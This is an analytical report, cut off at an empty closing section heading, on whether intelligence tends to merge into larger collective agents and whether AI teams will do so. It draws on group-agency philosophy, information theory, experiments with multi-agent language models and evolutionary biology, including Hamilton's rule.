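# Whether intelligence tends to merge into larger collective agents, and whether AI will do so

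## The claim and its four parts

A collective agent is a group that has its own goals and acts on them, beyond what its members want and do. Ant colonies are the standard candidate, while companies and states are more disputed. Single cells gave rise to animals, solitary insects to colonies, and villages to states. Some writers infer that intelligence tends to merge into larger agents, and that artificial intelligence will do the same. The idea goes back to Victorian biology and sociology, but it became a practical question only recently, when developers began to run AI systems in large teams.

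*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes one such team at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers set 1,000 instances (running copies) of one language model to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify. One instance led the other 999, and each worked on its own virtual machine without internet access. They shared a file repository and a database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. The researchers supplied 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 proved lemmas from an earlier run, and otherwise left the team to organise itself. It finished in 28.7 hours. The earlier run, in September 2026, had taken dozens of agents 11 days with a researcher directing them. Its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped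 working together effectively.

The agents that proved the theorem can be counted in several ways. The obvious count is a thousand, since each instance took in its surroundings, chose a next step and acted. One is also defensible, because the instances ran the same model, worked to the same end and produced a single proof. Someone could also count 1,001 by adding the team to its members. A sceptic could call the whole team an instrument of the researchers, who set the goal and whose software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each with encouragement to keep going.

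In *Principles of Sociology*, Herbert Spencer put one question before all others about human society: is a society a thing, or only a collective name for a number of individuals? The same question applies to teams of AI instances, and part of the answer may lie in how the instances treat each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when each can use the others as tools, sending a prompt and getting back a result, but stumble when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. A lead agent that uses 999 helpers as tools looks rather like a single agent. The number of instances is also partly a design choice. Developers often build a team where a single agent would perform better, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*.

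Nothing merged here, whatever the right count is. Merging means that separate agents give up independent goals or control to a larger agent. These instances were copies made for the job, so they had no independent goals to give up.

### Terms

In this report, an agent is a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts to achieve them. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in varied circumstances by using information. It comes in degrees, but perhaps not along a single scale. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes it as having many dimensions. If so, any claim about what happens as intelligence grows needs to specify which kind of intelligence.

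A collective agent is a group that itself meets the tests for agency, beyond the agency of its members. In blended agency, whether the member or the group is acting is a matter of degree or viewpoint. For example, when two parents decide to move house after months of talk, there may be no sharp answer to which of them decided, or whether "the family" did.

A group can perform well without being an agent. *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), a report on a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, uses the term "collective intelligence" for systems whose parts have some agency or intelligence themselves, when this is central to the intelligence of the whole. A computer with billions of transistors doesn't meet that definition, but the thousand provers do. Yet a group can pool information very well without having a goal. Jessica Flack, who studies collective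 computation, gave the workshop the example of monkeys that signal submission to animals they take to be dominant. Each monkey has seen only some of the fights in its group, but together the signals give a more accurate ranking than any one animal could work out. The ranking helps the monkeys avoid needless fights, and this can be explained without assuming that the troop has a goal.

Cooperation also differs from merging into a collective agent. A buyer and a seller both gain from a trade without creating a third party with its own aims.

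### Four claims in one

The claim that intelligence tends to merge bundles together four statements:

- The trend: larger agents have tended to form over time.
- The cause: intelligence makes this happen.
- The blending: individual and collective agency run together as intelligence grows.
- The forecast: AI will follow the same course.

Each part can be true while the next is false. For example, the trend could be real even if intelligence isn't its cause. The Portuguese man-of-war looks like one jellyfish but is a colony of polyps, each specialized for a particular task. It has no brain, so a larger whole can evidently form with almost no intelligence. Merging may even come before intelligence, the reverse of what the claim requires, since brains are organs of animals whose cells had already joined.

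Even if intelligence does drive the formation of larger agents, agency might not blend. People intelligent enough to draft a company's founding documents can create a body that owns property and sues its debtors, while every employee still knows which decisions are the company's and remains free to resign. Or the whole might absorb its parts so thoroughly that they have little agency left to blend, as with a liver cell in a body.

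Blending among humans would not settle whether AI systems will blend too. People take on the goals of their families and colleagues partly through affection, a shared upbringing and the difficulty of leaving, and AI systems may have no equivalent of these. But AI might also form larger agents for reasons that have no precedent in biology. For example, developers can start a thousand copies of a model for one job, which no ant queen or emperor could do. Showing that the trend in nature was an accident would therefore not refute the forecast about AI.

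### Who holds what

Evans and colleagues come close to making the whole claim. They regard each earlier leap in intelligence as the arrival of a new, socially aggregated unit of cognition, and they expect AI to extend the sequence as a society that grows like a city, not as one mind. They reverse the causal claim, however, because in their account aggregation produces intelligence. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) raises the possibility that AIs will merge instead of trading, so that "agent" becomes a fluid spectrum. The biologist Michael Levin, whom Millhouse and colleagues quote together with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, treats single cells as agents that help to assemble themselves into larger structures.

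Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, makes the boldest statement about the present. In a November 2025 talk, summarised in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have capabilities that individual humans lack. One of his examples was Kaizen, a postwar Japanese production system in which factory workers received carefully chosen information about the wider process and became better at improving their own step of it. Another was common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it too. All the emperor's subjects can see that he is naked, but they learn that the others see it too only when a child laughs aloud. Weyl judges intelligence less by whether a system completes tasks in a human-like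 way than by whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to new information according to an internal logic.

Most of this concerns how well groups perform, not whether they are agents. Kaizen works because better-informed workers keep making their own decisions, and a crowd that has just acquired common knowledge can act together but does not yet have an aim. A corporation with accounts, auditors and a board probably passes Weyl's test of self-monitoring, but it is much less clear that a culture does. Even the corporation would need goals of its own to count as an agent, and passing the test doesn't show that it has them. Weyl's practical conclusion is that engineers who build AI apart from people make it less useful, and make it dangerous because it lacks the feedback that would keep it stable. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether these groups are agents.

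K. Eric Drexler doubts a premise of the forecast, that AIs will be agents. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI as a pool of services that perform tasks, rather than the mind-like agent that earlier studies had assumed. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) traces common intuitions about intelligence to the fact that every earlier example of it evolved. If he is right, there may be no AI agents to merge.

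### Spencer and Wheeler

The modern claim has two precursors, one Victorian and one Edwardian, and neither matches it exactly. In *The Social Organism* (1860), Spencer listed four similarities between societies and living bodies. Both start small and grow, both become more complex, their parts come to depend on one another until none can live without the rest, and the whole outlives its members. He also listed four differences: a society has no definite outer form, its members are scattered instead of forming a continuous mass, they can move about, and all of them feel, whereas in an animal only a special tissue does. Spencer argued away most of these differences by pointing to simple plants and animals that resemble societies in the same respects. He softened the last one but kept it. He wrote that a society has "no corporate consciousness" and that its members cannot lose theirs, and he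 concluded that it is wrong to sacrifice their welfare to a supposed benefit of the state.

In 1860 Spencer described a trend towards larger societies and attributed it to geography and conquest. A tribe that outgrows its simple organisation or its supply of game tends to split. Where the terrain keeps the offshoots from migrating far, as with the Scottish clans, they stay in contact and in time become a nation. Strong groups also subjugate weak neighbours, a point Spencer took from the historian François Guizot. Intelligence plays little part in this account, and Spencer ruled out a merging of minds altogether.

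Critics soon accused Spencer of contradicting himself. A body obeys its brain, they said, so a society that resembles a body should have a strong central government, which Spencer opposed. *Herbert Spencer and the Disunity of the Social Organism*, a 2003 historical study by Elwick, argues that Spencer had a different kind of body in mind. He saw an organism as an assembly of parts that each pursue their own interest. His models were animals such as the centipede, which has a small nerve centre in each segment, and the sea squirt, which can live alone or in a colony. His friend Thomas Henry Huxley believed that the brain commands the body, and denied that compound organisms were possible at all. Huxley's view prevailed. The dispute is still relevant to AI teams. The thousand provers had a lead that handed out work, as in Huxley's view, but they also had a shared database through which helpers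 could coordinate without the lead.

In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, a 1910 lecture published in 1911, the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued that an ant colony is literally an organism. He defined an organism as a coordinated, and therefore individual, system of activities that obtains and assimilates substances, produces other systems like itself, and protects itself and usually its offspring. An ant colony does all of these things. The queen and the young fertile males and females correspond to an animal's reproductive cells, and the sterile workers and soldiers to the rest of its body. The colony can also regrow lost parts. If an experimenter removes all the workers from a young colony, a queen with enough stored fat will rear a new brood. If the experimenter removes only the queen, a worker will often begin to lay eggs, though it cannot fully replace her. No ant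 is in charge, and Wheeler rejected attempts to posit a hidden controller, whether the "spirit of the hive" or the immaterial "entelechy" of the biologist Hans Driesch.

Wheeler concluded from this that every organism has a strong tendency to seek out others and either assimilate them or cooperate with them to form a more comprehensive and efficient individual. This general law is very close to the present claim.

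Wheeler's own observations complicate the law. He noted that a colony generally resists fusion with other colonies, of its own or another species, and defends itself fiercely, and he counted this as a mark of its individuality. A group that has become an individual may then be harder to merge further. Some of the mixed colonies he described formed by capture, in which a parasitic queen enters a foreign nest, kills its queen or brings about her death, and lives off the workers' labour. Wheeler's definition of an organism covers feeding, breeding and defence but does not require goals or a representation of the world, so a colony could meet it without being an agent.

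### What would count as evidence

Evidence for the trend should show how often separate agents have joined, how often larger ones have broken up, and what share of organisms or people now live inside the larger units. A list of mergers is not enough, because any process that starts from small things will produce some large ones. Repeated, independent mergers that seldom reverse would support the trend, while frequent break-ups or long competition that never yields a larger unit would count against it. Millidge's example of such competition is plankton, which compete intensely and have stayed diverse, with no super-organism displacing the rest.

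If intelligence causes agents to merge, it should rise before a merger and not only after it. More intelligent species or societies should also form larger agents than less intelligent ones with similar kinship, terrain and enemies. Mergers among brainless creatures show that intelligence is unnecessary for merging, but it could still have an effect. Clever animals that live mostly alone, such as octopuses, count more against the causal claim.

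Blending is the hardest of the four parts to test, because a vague boundary looks much like one that observers have failed to find. The informative cases are those where a member's interest conflicts with the group's. A member that always follows its own interest is at most cooperating, while one that never does has become a mere part of the group. If the blending claim is right, members will fall between these extremes, so that neither their own goals nor the group's explain their behaviour alone, and this will be more common among more intelligent members. Evidence that greater intelligence mainly makes members better at bargaining and at leaving the group would count against the claim.

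For the forecast to hold, AI agents that start with different goals, or that serve different people, would have to hand control to a joint agent and stay with it even when they would gain by leaving. Cooperation among a thousand copies of one model with the same assignment is weak evidence of that. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test. It placed AI models in four simulated settings where several users shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The separate agents did not merge into an effective whole, which is some evidence against the forecast. But the same result gives users a reason to replace their separate agents with one, which would put a single agent in charge without any merger.

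## How to tell whether a group is an agent

Whether agents have merged depends on what counts as an agent, and it is seldom obvious whether a group does. Researchers have proposed several tests, but they measure different things, so a group can pass one and fail another.

### Predicting a group from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics, as with a volcano. From the design stance, the observer assumes it will work as its maker intended, as with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, the observer credits it with beliefs and goals and works out what it would sensibly do. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". Under this definition, which Christian List quotes in *Group Agency and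 Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it doesn't matter what the thing is made of.

For a group, the test is whether ascribing goals to the whole predicts its behaviour better than tracking the members. When an airline cuts its fares on a busy route, an analyst who treats a rival airline as a profit-seeker can predict that the rival will match the cut, without knowing who works in its pricing department. By contrast, an analyst who knows what errands each shopper in a mall has to run can't predict anything more by treating the shoppers as one agent. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, uses this test in *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the AI model Claude. He is interested in "superagents", groups for which it is useful to treat both the whole and its members as agents.

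Something can easily pass this test without being an agent. Light entering water bends along the path that takes the least time, so a physicist could predict its path correctly by assuming that it wants to arrive as soon as possible. But ordinary optics predicts the same path without that assumption. Success with the intentional stance is evidence of agency only where simpler explanations do worse, and how much worse they do depends partly on the observer. For example, someone who could follow every employee at once might be able to predict what a company does without treating it as an agent.

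List holds that agency is more than a convenient way for observers to describe an entity. He uses the familiar conditions that an agent represents its surroundings, has goals and acts on them. Being able to predict an entity's behavior from its goals is good evidence that it meets these conditions, but this predictability is not what makes it an agent.

His argument that some groups meet them has two premises. The first is that social scientists cannot make sense of certain organisations without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as maximising profit, for example, and scholars of international relations model the Cold War as a game between two players. The second is that if we cannot explain how something behaves without attributing a property to it, we have provisional reason to think it has that property. Pedestrians on a street, workers on strike and villagers who jointly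 provide a public good all fail this test, because the individuals' own aims explain what they do. A trade union with officers and a strike fund might pass, even though the strikers alone do not.

The first premise is the weaker one. A model can be useful because it simplifies, and economists who treat a firm as a single mind may do so only to avoid modelling its managers. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts group agency with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who used experiments to study how people come to share intentions. If we can explain everything a group does in terms of synchronised individuals, we don't need to posit a further agent.

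List also describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with social instead of electronic hardware. A team of AI instances would then combine both kinds of hardware, and the same three conditions would apply to it.

### When consistent members form an inconsistent group

If a group is to act on its beliefs, those beliefs should not contradict each other, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose three regulators are deciding whether to approve a drug, and they agree that they should approve it only if it works (P) and is safe (Q).

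| | P: it works | Q: it is safe | P and Q: approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when every regulator's beliefs are consistent, majority voting can leave the group believing that a drug works, that it is safe, and that it is not both safe and effective. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges.

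Changing the voting rule does not help much. List and Philip Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of consistent opinions.
- It counts every member equally.
- It settles each statement only from the votes on that statement, and treats all statements alike.
- It gives the group a definite answer on every statement, and the answers are consistent.

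The proof for three members is short. Because the rule treats all members alike and all statements alike, only the number of yes votes matters. Two votes for a statement mean one vote for its negation, and the group must accept exactly one of the pair, so the rule has to give opposite results for one vote and for two. If two votes are enough and one is not, the regulators accept P and accept Q but reject "P and Q". If one vote is enough and two are not, they reject P and reject Q but accept "P and Q". Both outcomes are contradictory. The same reasoning covers larger groups with an odd number of members, and in a group with an even number, a tie is enough to make the rule fail.

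A group that wants to stay consistent therefore has to give up one of the conditions. It could let one member decide, leave some questions open, or admit only people whose opinions line up. It could also stop settling each statement separately, but the regulators would then overrule a majority of their members on something. If they vote on whether the drug works and whether it is safe, and derive the decision from those votes, the group approves a drug that two of its three members want to reject. If they vote only on approval, they reject the drug, and to stay consistent they have to deny either that it works or that it is safe, although a majority believes each.

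The group can even overrule all of its members. Suppose that approval also requires the drug to be affordable, and that each regulator doubts a different one of the three requirements. Each requirement then passes by two votes to one, so the group approves the drug although every regulator opposes approval. List notes that in extreme cases a group can hold an attitude that none of its members share. When the group acts on such an attitude, an observer who knows only whether each member favors approval will predict the wrong decision.

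This is the best argument that a group's mind, if it has one, is not just its members' minds added up, but it doesn't show that the group has goals. A spreadsheet has no goals, yet using one to count the votes on P and Q and combine the results with "and" would overrule the regulators in the same way.

The theorem also applies to AI instances. Copies of one model that have read different files can disagree in the same pattern as the regulators. A lead agent that combines their reports will then also have to overrule most of them on at least one question.

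### How well the whole predicts itself

Some researchers leave beliefs and goals aside and look only at how a system changes over time. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) defines an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. Such an individual need not reproduce, so the theory differs from the evolutionary test of whether a group reproduces as a whole. Individuality comes in degrees and can be nested, so an ant and its colony may both have some.

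The theory relies on mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about one thing that an observer loses by learning another. Write S for the system's present state, E for the state of its environment and S′ for the system's next state. Krakauer and colleagues then define three quantities:

- Organismal individuality, I(S′; S), is how well the system's present predicts its future.
- Colonial individuality, I(S′; S | E), is how much the system's present adds for someone who already knows the environment.
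- Environmental determination, I(S′; E | S), is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system.

Three imaginary lamps show how these differ. The environment is a fair coin that someone tosses every second, and the scores are in bits.

| Lamp | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinks on and off every second, ignoring the coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lights up on heads and goes dark on tails | 0 | 0 | 1 |
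| Changes its state on heads and keeps it on tails | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the third lamp, knowing only the lamp's state or only the coin flip doesn't help predict what happens next, but the two together determine it. Krakauer and colleagues see this kind of dependence in organisms such as microbes, which regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings.

The blinking lamp gets the highest possible score on the first two measures but is clearly not an agent, so the scores alone do not rule it out. Krakauer and colleagues add that living individuals also correct deviations, as a body does with its temperature, and this requirement would exclude the lamp.

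The scores also don't show where an individual ends. In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), an earlier version of the theory, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed adding parts to a system until adding more no longer made its future easier to predict. Including an animal's metabolism along with its movements should improve the prediction, while including another animal's legs should not. But the organismal and colonial scores can never fall when the system grows, so they can't rule out a boundary that is too wide. According to the 2020 version, a precise boundary would require some penalty for size. The results also depend on which variables a researcher measures and over what period.

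Tests like these make it easy to mistake order for goals. Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, computed the organismal score for simulated species that reproduce, mutate and affect each other's survival. They ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations at each mutation rate. When mutations were rare, groups of three to nine species scored higher for their size than single species did. Near the mutation rate at which stable populations disappear, single species scored highest. The paper describes the successful groups as having more "information-theoretic agency" than a single species. But the groups last because their members' effects on each other balance, and nothing in the model represents its surroundings or wants anything.

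A better way to check for goals is to interfere with the group and see whether it pursues the same end by other means. Foraging ants pass this test, because they find another way to the food when someone blocks their trail. The simulated groups fail it, because when a disruptive mutant upsets one, its species die out and a different set takes over.

### Information that no member has

A group can also have information that none of its members has. Suppose a safe's one-digit code is the last digit of the sum of two random numbers, and two colleagues each know one of the numbers. Neither alone knows anything about the code, but together they can work it out. Information theorists call this synergy. They distinguish it from redundant information, which several members have, and unique information, which only one has.

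Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in teams of AI agents. Ten instances of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each picked a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and were not told how many others there were. After each round they were told only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by going higher, the total overshoots and then swings back, so the agents have to respond in different ways. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which every agent had a persona, and 200 in which the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might do.

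One of Riedl's measures starts with how well the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next. It then subtracts how well each agent's own guess predicts that error:

I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + … + I(X₁₀; V′)]

Here V is the group's error now, V′ is its error in the next round, and each X is one agent's guess. A positive score means that V predicts V′ better than the agents' guesses do when their separate contributions are added up.

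The typical score was above zero with all three sets of instructions, after correction for statistical bias. But only about 3.5% of the groups passed a significance test individually, no more than chance would produce, so the finding depends on pooling hundreds of groups. A developer could learn little from it about whether one particular team was integrated.

The instruction to think about the other agents had a clearer effect. The combined guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error only in groups that received this instruction. Even in those groups, the guesses of all three predicted the error no better than those of the best two, which suggests that the groups were stable because pairs of agents had aligned rather than because of any larger structure. Riedl cautions that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition, since it also arises in simple systems such as models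 of contagion.

The three kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they hit the target, so a group can become more integrated without performing better. A group can also perform well without being an agent, which makes performance a poor guide to agency. If 100 people who have never met guess the weight of an ox, and their errors are independent and typically about 50 kg, the average of their guesses will typically be only about 5 kg out.

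A group can perform terribly and still be an agent. One example, which List takes from Pettit, is the company that ran the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. The ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people, and an inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were dreadful. No individual was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm, and theorists of group agency often argue that the company itself should answer for such failures.

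Tests for synergy have a further weakness that matters for AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) points out that cloned or synchronised parts can supply only redundant information. Suppose ten copies of a model act in lockstep, and one bit is enough to describe what they will do next. The group's state predicts that bit, and so does each copy's state, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. A thousand such copies would score −999, so the more copies act in lockstep, the less they count as a whole by this measure.

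The result also depends on what a researcher counts as a part. Riedl and Rosas describe signs of synergy between components inside a single language model as well as between agents. A positive score therefore shows that some parts are integrated, but it doesn't show whether the agent is a single model or the whole group.

Even counting copies is difficult, because nothing in the contents of two exact copies tells them apart. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) addresses this problem for patterns in cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. It proposes intervening in the system and measuring how much information the two copies then share. With AI instances, a researcher could give one a new file and see whether the others' behaviour changes, as it often would in a team with a shared database.

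### One theory for every level

Kulveit thinks the underlying problem is a lack of mathematics. He wants a theory that treats the whole and its parts as the same kind of object, so that the same mathematics can describe both an employee and the company. These objects must have something like beliefs and goals. The theory must also be able to describe real situations, such as a conflict between levels, a whole that gains agency at its members' expense, or a company that wants its staff to be more loyal.

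As far as Kulveit knows, no such theory exists. He gives the example of a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract, which falls short because a contract is not an agent and cannot itself vote. List and Pettit's framework comes closer, since it turns sets of judgements into another set of judgements, but it leaves out goals and actions. Kulveit considers Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames a good attempt, though better suited to actions than to beliefs or goals. He is more drawn to active inference, a theory linked to neuroscience that tries to express everything about an agent as beliefs. In its more brain-inspired versions, prediction and control run both up and down between levels. He compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when people understood conflict and cooperation piecemeal, through military strategy, gambling and ethics.

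A comment under the conversation sketches a toy theory that does treat both levels alike. A person or a group has intent if some set of beliefs and desires would make its choice the single best one available. Suppose that two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, and that both toss. Each player has intent, because tossing can be the best choice for someone who believes that the opponent's move depends on their own. The pair has no intent, because it would do at least as well by picking its favourite outcome outright, so tossing can't be its single best choice.

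The toy model is too permissive to serve as a test. Two strangers who both happen to choose heads would count as having collective intent, because a pair that wanted two heads would have done the same. The commenter calls the model extremely simplistic and expects a full theory to need much more groundwork.

### Four groups compared

Without a common theory, the tests have to be applied side by side. Most of the entries below are estimates, not measurements.

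| Group | Do its goals predict it better than tracking its members? | Does it represent, want and act? | What would the information tests show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant colony | Often, as when it finds a new route to food | It stores information in trails and acts on it, but whether it wants anything is unclear | Colony and ants could both score as individuals |
| Company | Often, for example on prices and investment | Yes, through accounts, objectives and contracts | Probably a high score, because records and routines outlast the staff |
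| Market | Rarely, since buyers' and sellers' own goals explain prices | Prices carry information, but the market has no goal and takes no action | Possibly a high score, because today's prices predict tomorrow's |
| Team of AI instances | Unclear when every instance has the same goal | It can have shared notes and act jointly, but its goal may be only the one in each member's instructions | Copies in lockstep would score badly, and specialists might score well |

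The company has the strongest claim to being an agent. The market has almost none, though it may score high on information. The ant colony is harder to place because ants do not vote on connected statements, so the discursive dilemma hardly applies to them. The case for calling the colony an agent depends on how it responds to obstacles.

The thousand instances that proved Fermat's Last Theorem are even harder to classify. If the researchers had replaced every instance halfway through, the newcomers could have carried on from the notes and the task list, much as a company survives a change of staff. That is a reason to regard the team as an agent. But each newcomer would also have received the assignment, so an observer who looked only at the individual instances would have predicted the same behaviour. Treating the team as an agent predicts different behaviour only if the team pursues a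 goal that is not in its members' instructions, or keeps to a plan that most members would reject if asked separately.

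## What makes separate organisms become one

Biologists usually decide whether a group has become one thing by asking how it reproduces. A liver cell's genes reach the next generation only when the whole animal breeds, whereas a wolf can leave its pack and found another. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry pointed out that, throughout the history of life, units that once reproduced separately have repeatedly come to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined into genomes, simple microbes combined into the complex cells of plants and animals, those cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Biologists now call such a change a transition in individuality. These transitions are puzzling because natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, yet most ants in a colony leave none.

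*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for a completed transition. Members must be unable to reproduce outside the group, and they must have so little conflict that biologists can treat the group as a single organism maximising its own reproduction. Some groups meet only one of these conditions.

| Group | Do members depend on the group to reproduce? | Is conflict negligible? |
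|---|---|---|
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes |
| Aphids and the *Buchnera* bacteria inside them | Yes | Yes |
| *Melipona* bees | Yes | No, 5–14% of individuals wastefully compete to become queens |
| Social aphids | No, queens can breed without their soldiers | Yes |
| Slime moulds, amoebae that gather when conditions are harsh | No | No |
| Bean plants and the bacteria in their roots | No | No |

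West and colleagues argue that human societies, like slime moulds, meet neither condition. A seaweed meets both, but few people would say it has goals, so a transition in individuality need not produce an agent.

### From a crowd to a body

Separate organisms become one in three stages that can overlap, according to *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023). A group forms, something keeps it stable, and then its members change until they are parts of a single organism.

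Organisms form a group only if joining benefits them. Cells that clump together are harder for predators to eat and waste less of what they secrete. Insects that raise young together can keep a brood alive after a parent dies. Even unrelated ant queens sometimes start a nest together, because each is more likely to succeed than she would be alone.

Any group that produces a shared benefit then attracts cheats. A cell that uses what its neighbours secrete but secretes nothing itself can grow faster than they do, and its descendants may take over. One remedy is to make the members so closely related that cheating gains them nothing. Another is to stop cheats directly. Honeybee workers destroy each other's eggs so efficiently that natural selection favours workers that don't try to lay. Many animals combine the two remedies by growing from a single cell and, early in life, setting aside the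 cells that will become eggs or sperm, so a mutant cell in the gut can't pass its genes to the next generation.

Finally, members specialise. This helps when the return on a task grows faster than the effort put into it. Suppose two cells must both swim and reproduce, each has one unit of effort, and the return on a task is the square of the effort put in. If both cells split their effort evenly, the pair gets 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 from each task. If one only swims and the other only reproduces, the pair gets 1 from each. If the return were instead the square root of the effort, the even split would give about 1.4 from each task and specialising would still give only 1. Some green algae specialise in this way, with large cells that reproduce and small ones that beat their tails to keep the colony afloat. The small cells leave no descendants, so the arrangement can last only if the large ones carry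 the same genes.

Specialists can then lose abilities they no longer use. In some termites, queens can't rear young without workers, and workers can't reproduce. Chance can also remove mildly useful genes, especially in the small asexual populations common among bacteria that live inside animals. The host may then evolve to do the missing job. West and colleagues found almost no research on why particular abilities disappear, so this last stage is the least understood.

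When members of one species form a group, they specialise only afterwards, so the benefits of specialisation can't explain why the group formed.

### Relatives and unlike partners

The biologist David Queller distinguished fraternal transitions, in which relatives join, from egalitarian ones, in which unlike partners do. Bodies and insect colonies arose through fraternal transitions. The complex cell arose through an egalitarian one, when one microbe engulfed another. The engulfed microbe's descendants are now the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

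Relatives start out alike, so at first they gain only from being in a larger group, but they have similar interests because they share genes. Partners from different species can help each other from the start because each can already do something the other can't, but they share no genes through which one could benefit from the other's offspring. Joint inheritance can solve this problem. Bacteria that pass only from a mother to her young, as *Buchnera* does in aphids, can have more descendants only by helping her have more.

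Partners that can move between hosts need another incentive to cooperate. Bean plants give more resources to root bacteria that cooperate more, and some squid expel bacteria that fail to glow. These sanctions keep the partners cooperating, but West and colleagues doubt that sanctions suppress competition enough for host and partner to merge. The bean plant can still grow without its bacteria.

### Hamilton's rule

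In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how helping can spread even when it reduces the helper's own reproduction. A gene for helping spreads if

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is their relatedness, which runs from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones. The gene loses copies through the helper and gains them through relatives who are likely to carry it too.

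A young insect that could stay home and raise siblings faces a slightly different choice, because it is related to its own offspring by only 0.5. It should stay if

b × (relatedness to siblings) > c × 0.5

In diploid species, where every animal has two copies of each gene, relatedness to siblings depends on how many males the mother mated with. A gene in the helper has an even chance of having come from the mother, and a sibling then has an even chance of carrying the same copy, which contributes 0.25 to their relatedness. If the gene came from the father instead, a sibling can have inherited the same copy only if it has the same father. With one father this adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5, which equals the helper's relatedness to its own offspring. Natural selection then favors helping if it yields even slightly more than one sibling for each offspring the helper gives up.

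If the mother mated equally with two males, the father's side contributes 0.125, and average relatedness falls to 0.375. A helper must then raise 0.5 ÷ 0.375 = 1.33 siblings for each offspring it gives up. With n mates the threshold is 2n/(n + 1), which is 1.5 for three mates and approaches 2 as n grows.

West and colleagues argue that a good nest site can't make up for the lower relatedness that results when a queen mates more than once, because Hamilton's rule marks the point at which relatives cooperate, and merging demands more. Suppose the queen has mated twice and each helper raises two siblings for every offspring she forgoes. Helping pays, because 2 × 0.375 = 0.75 is more than 0.5. But a helper would still gain by replacing one of the queen's eggs with her own, since her relatedness is 0.375 to the queen's offspring and 0.5 to her own. A bigger benefit from helping makes the colony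 more productive but doesn't remove this incentive. If the queen has mated only once, the helper is equally related to both and gains nothing from the swap.

The arithmetic is more complicated for ants, bees and wasps, because their males hatch from unfertilised eggs and have only one copy of each gene. A worker whose mother mated once is related by 0.75 to her sisters and 0.25 to her brothers. The average is still 0.5, but she is more closely related to her own sons (0.5) and her sisters' sons (0.375) than to her brothers, so she and her sisters do best if workers lay the male eggs. If the queen mates with more than two males, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons drops below 0.25. Each worker then does better if the others raise the queen's sons instead of their own, so she can gain by destroying their eggs. This is why West and colleagues think that many bees and wasps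 merged in two steps, with queens mating with one male at first and with several later.

Biologists disagree about how much conflict there was at the start. Jacobus Boomsma holds that colonies with permanent worker castes descend only from closed families with one mother and one father for life, so there was no conflict to resolve. Bourke agrees that such workers had no reason to prefer their own offspring to siblings. But he points out that a larva that becomes a worker when it could have become a queen gives up offspring, related to it by 0.5, for nieces and nephews, related by 0.25 in diploid species. And when a worker replaces the old queen, the other workers get nieces and nephews instead of siblings. In a clone, all these values are 1, so there is no conflict between cells until mutations make them differ.

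Cooperation that starts with coercion can also become voluntary. In the model in *Eusociality through conflict dissolution*, mothers first manipulate their offspring into staying to help. With this help, mothers evolve to specialise in laying eggs, which makes each helper's work more productive. Eventually the benefit of helping is so large that offspring do best by staying voluntarily.

### What the record of species shows

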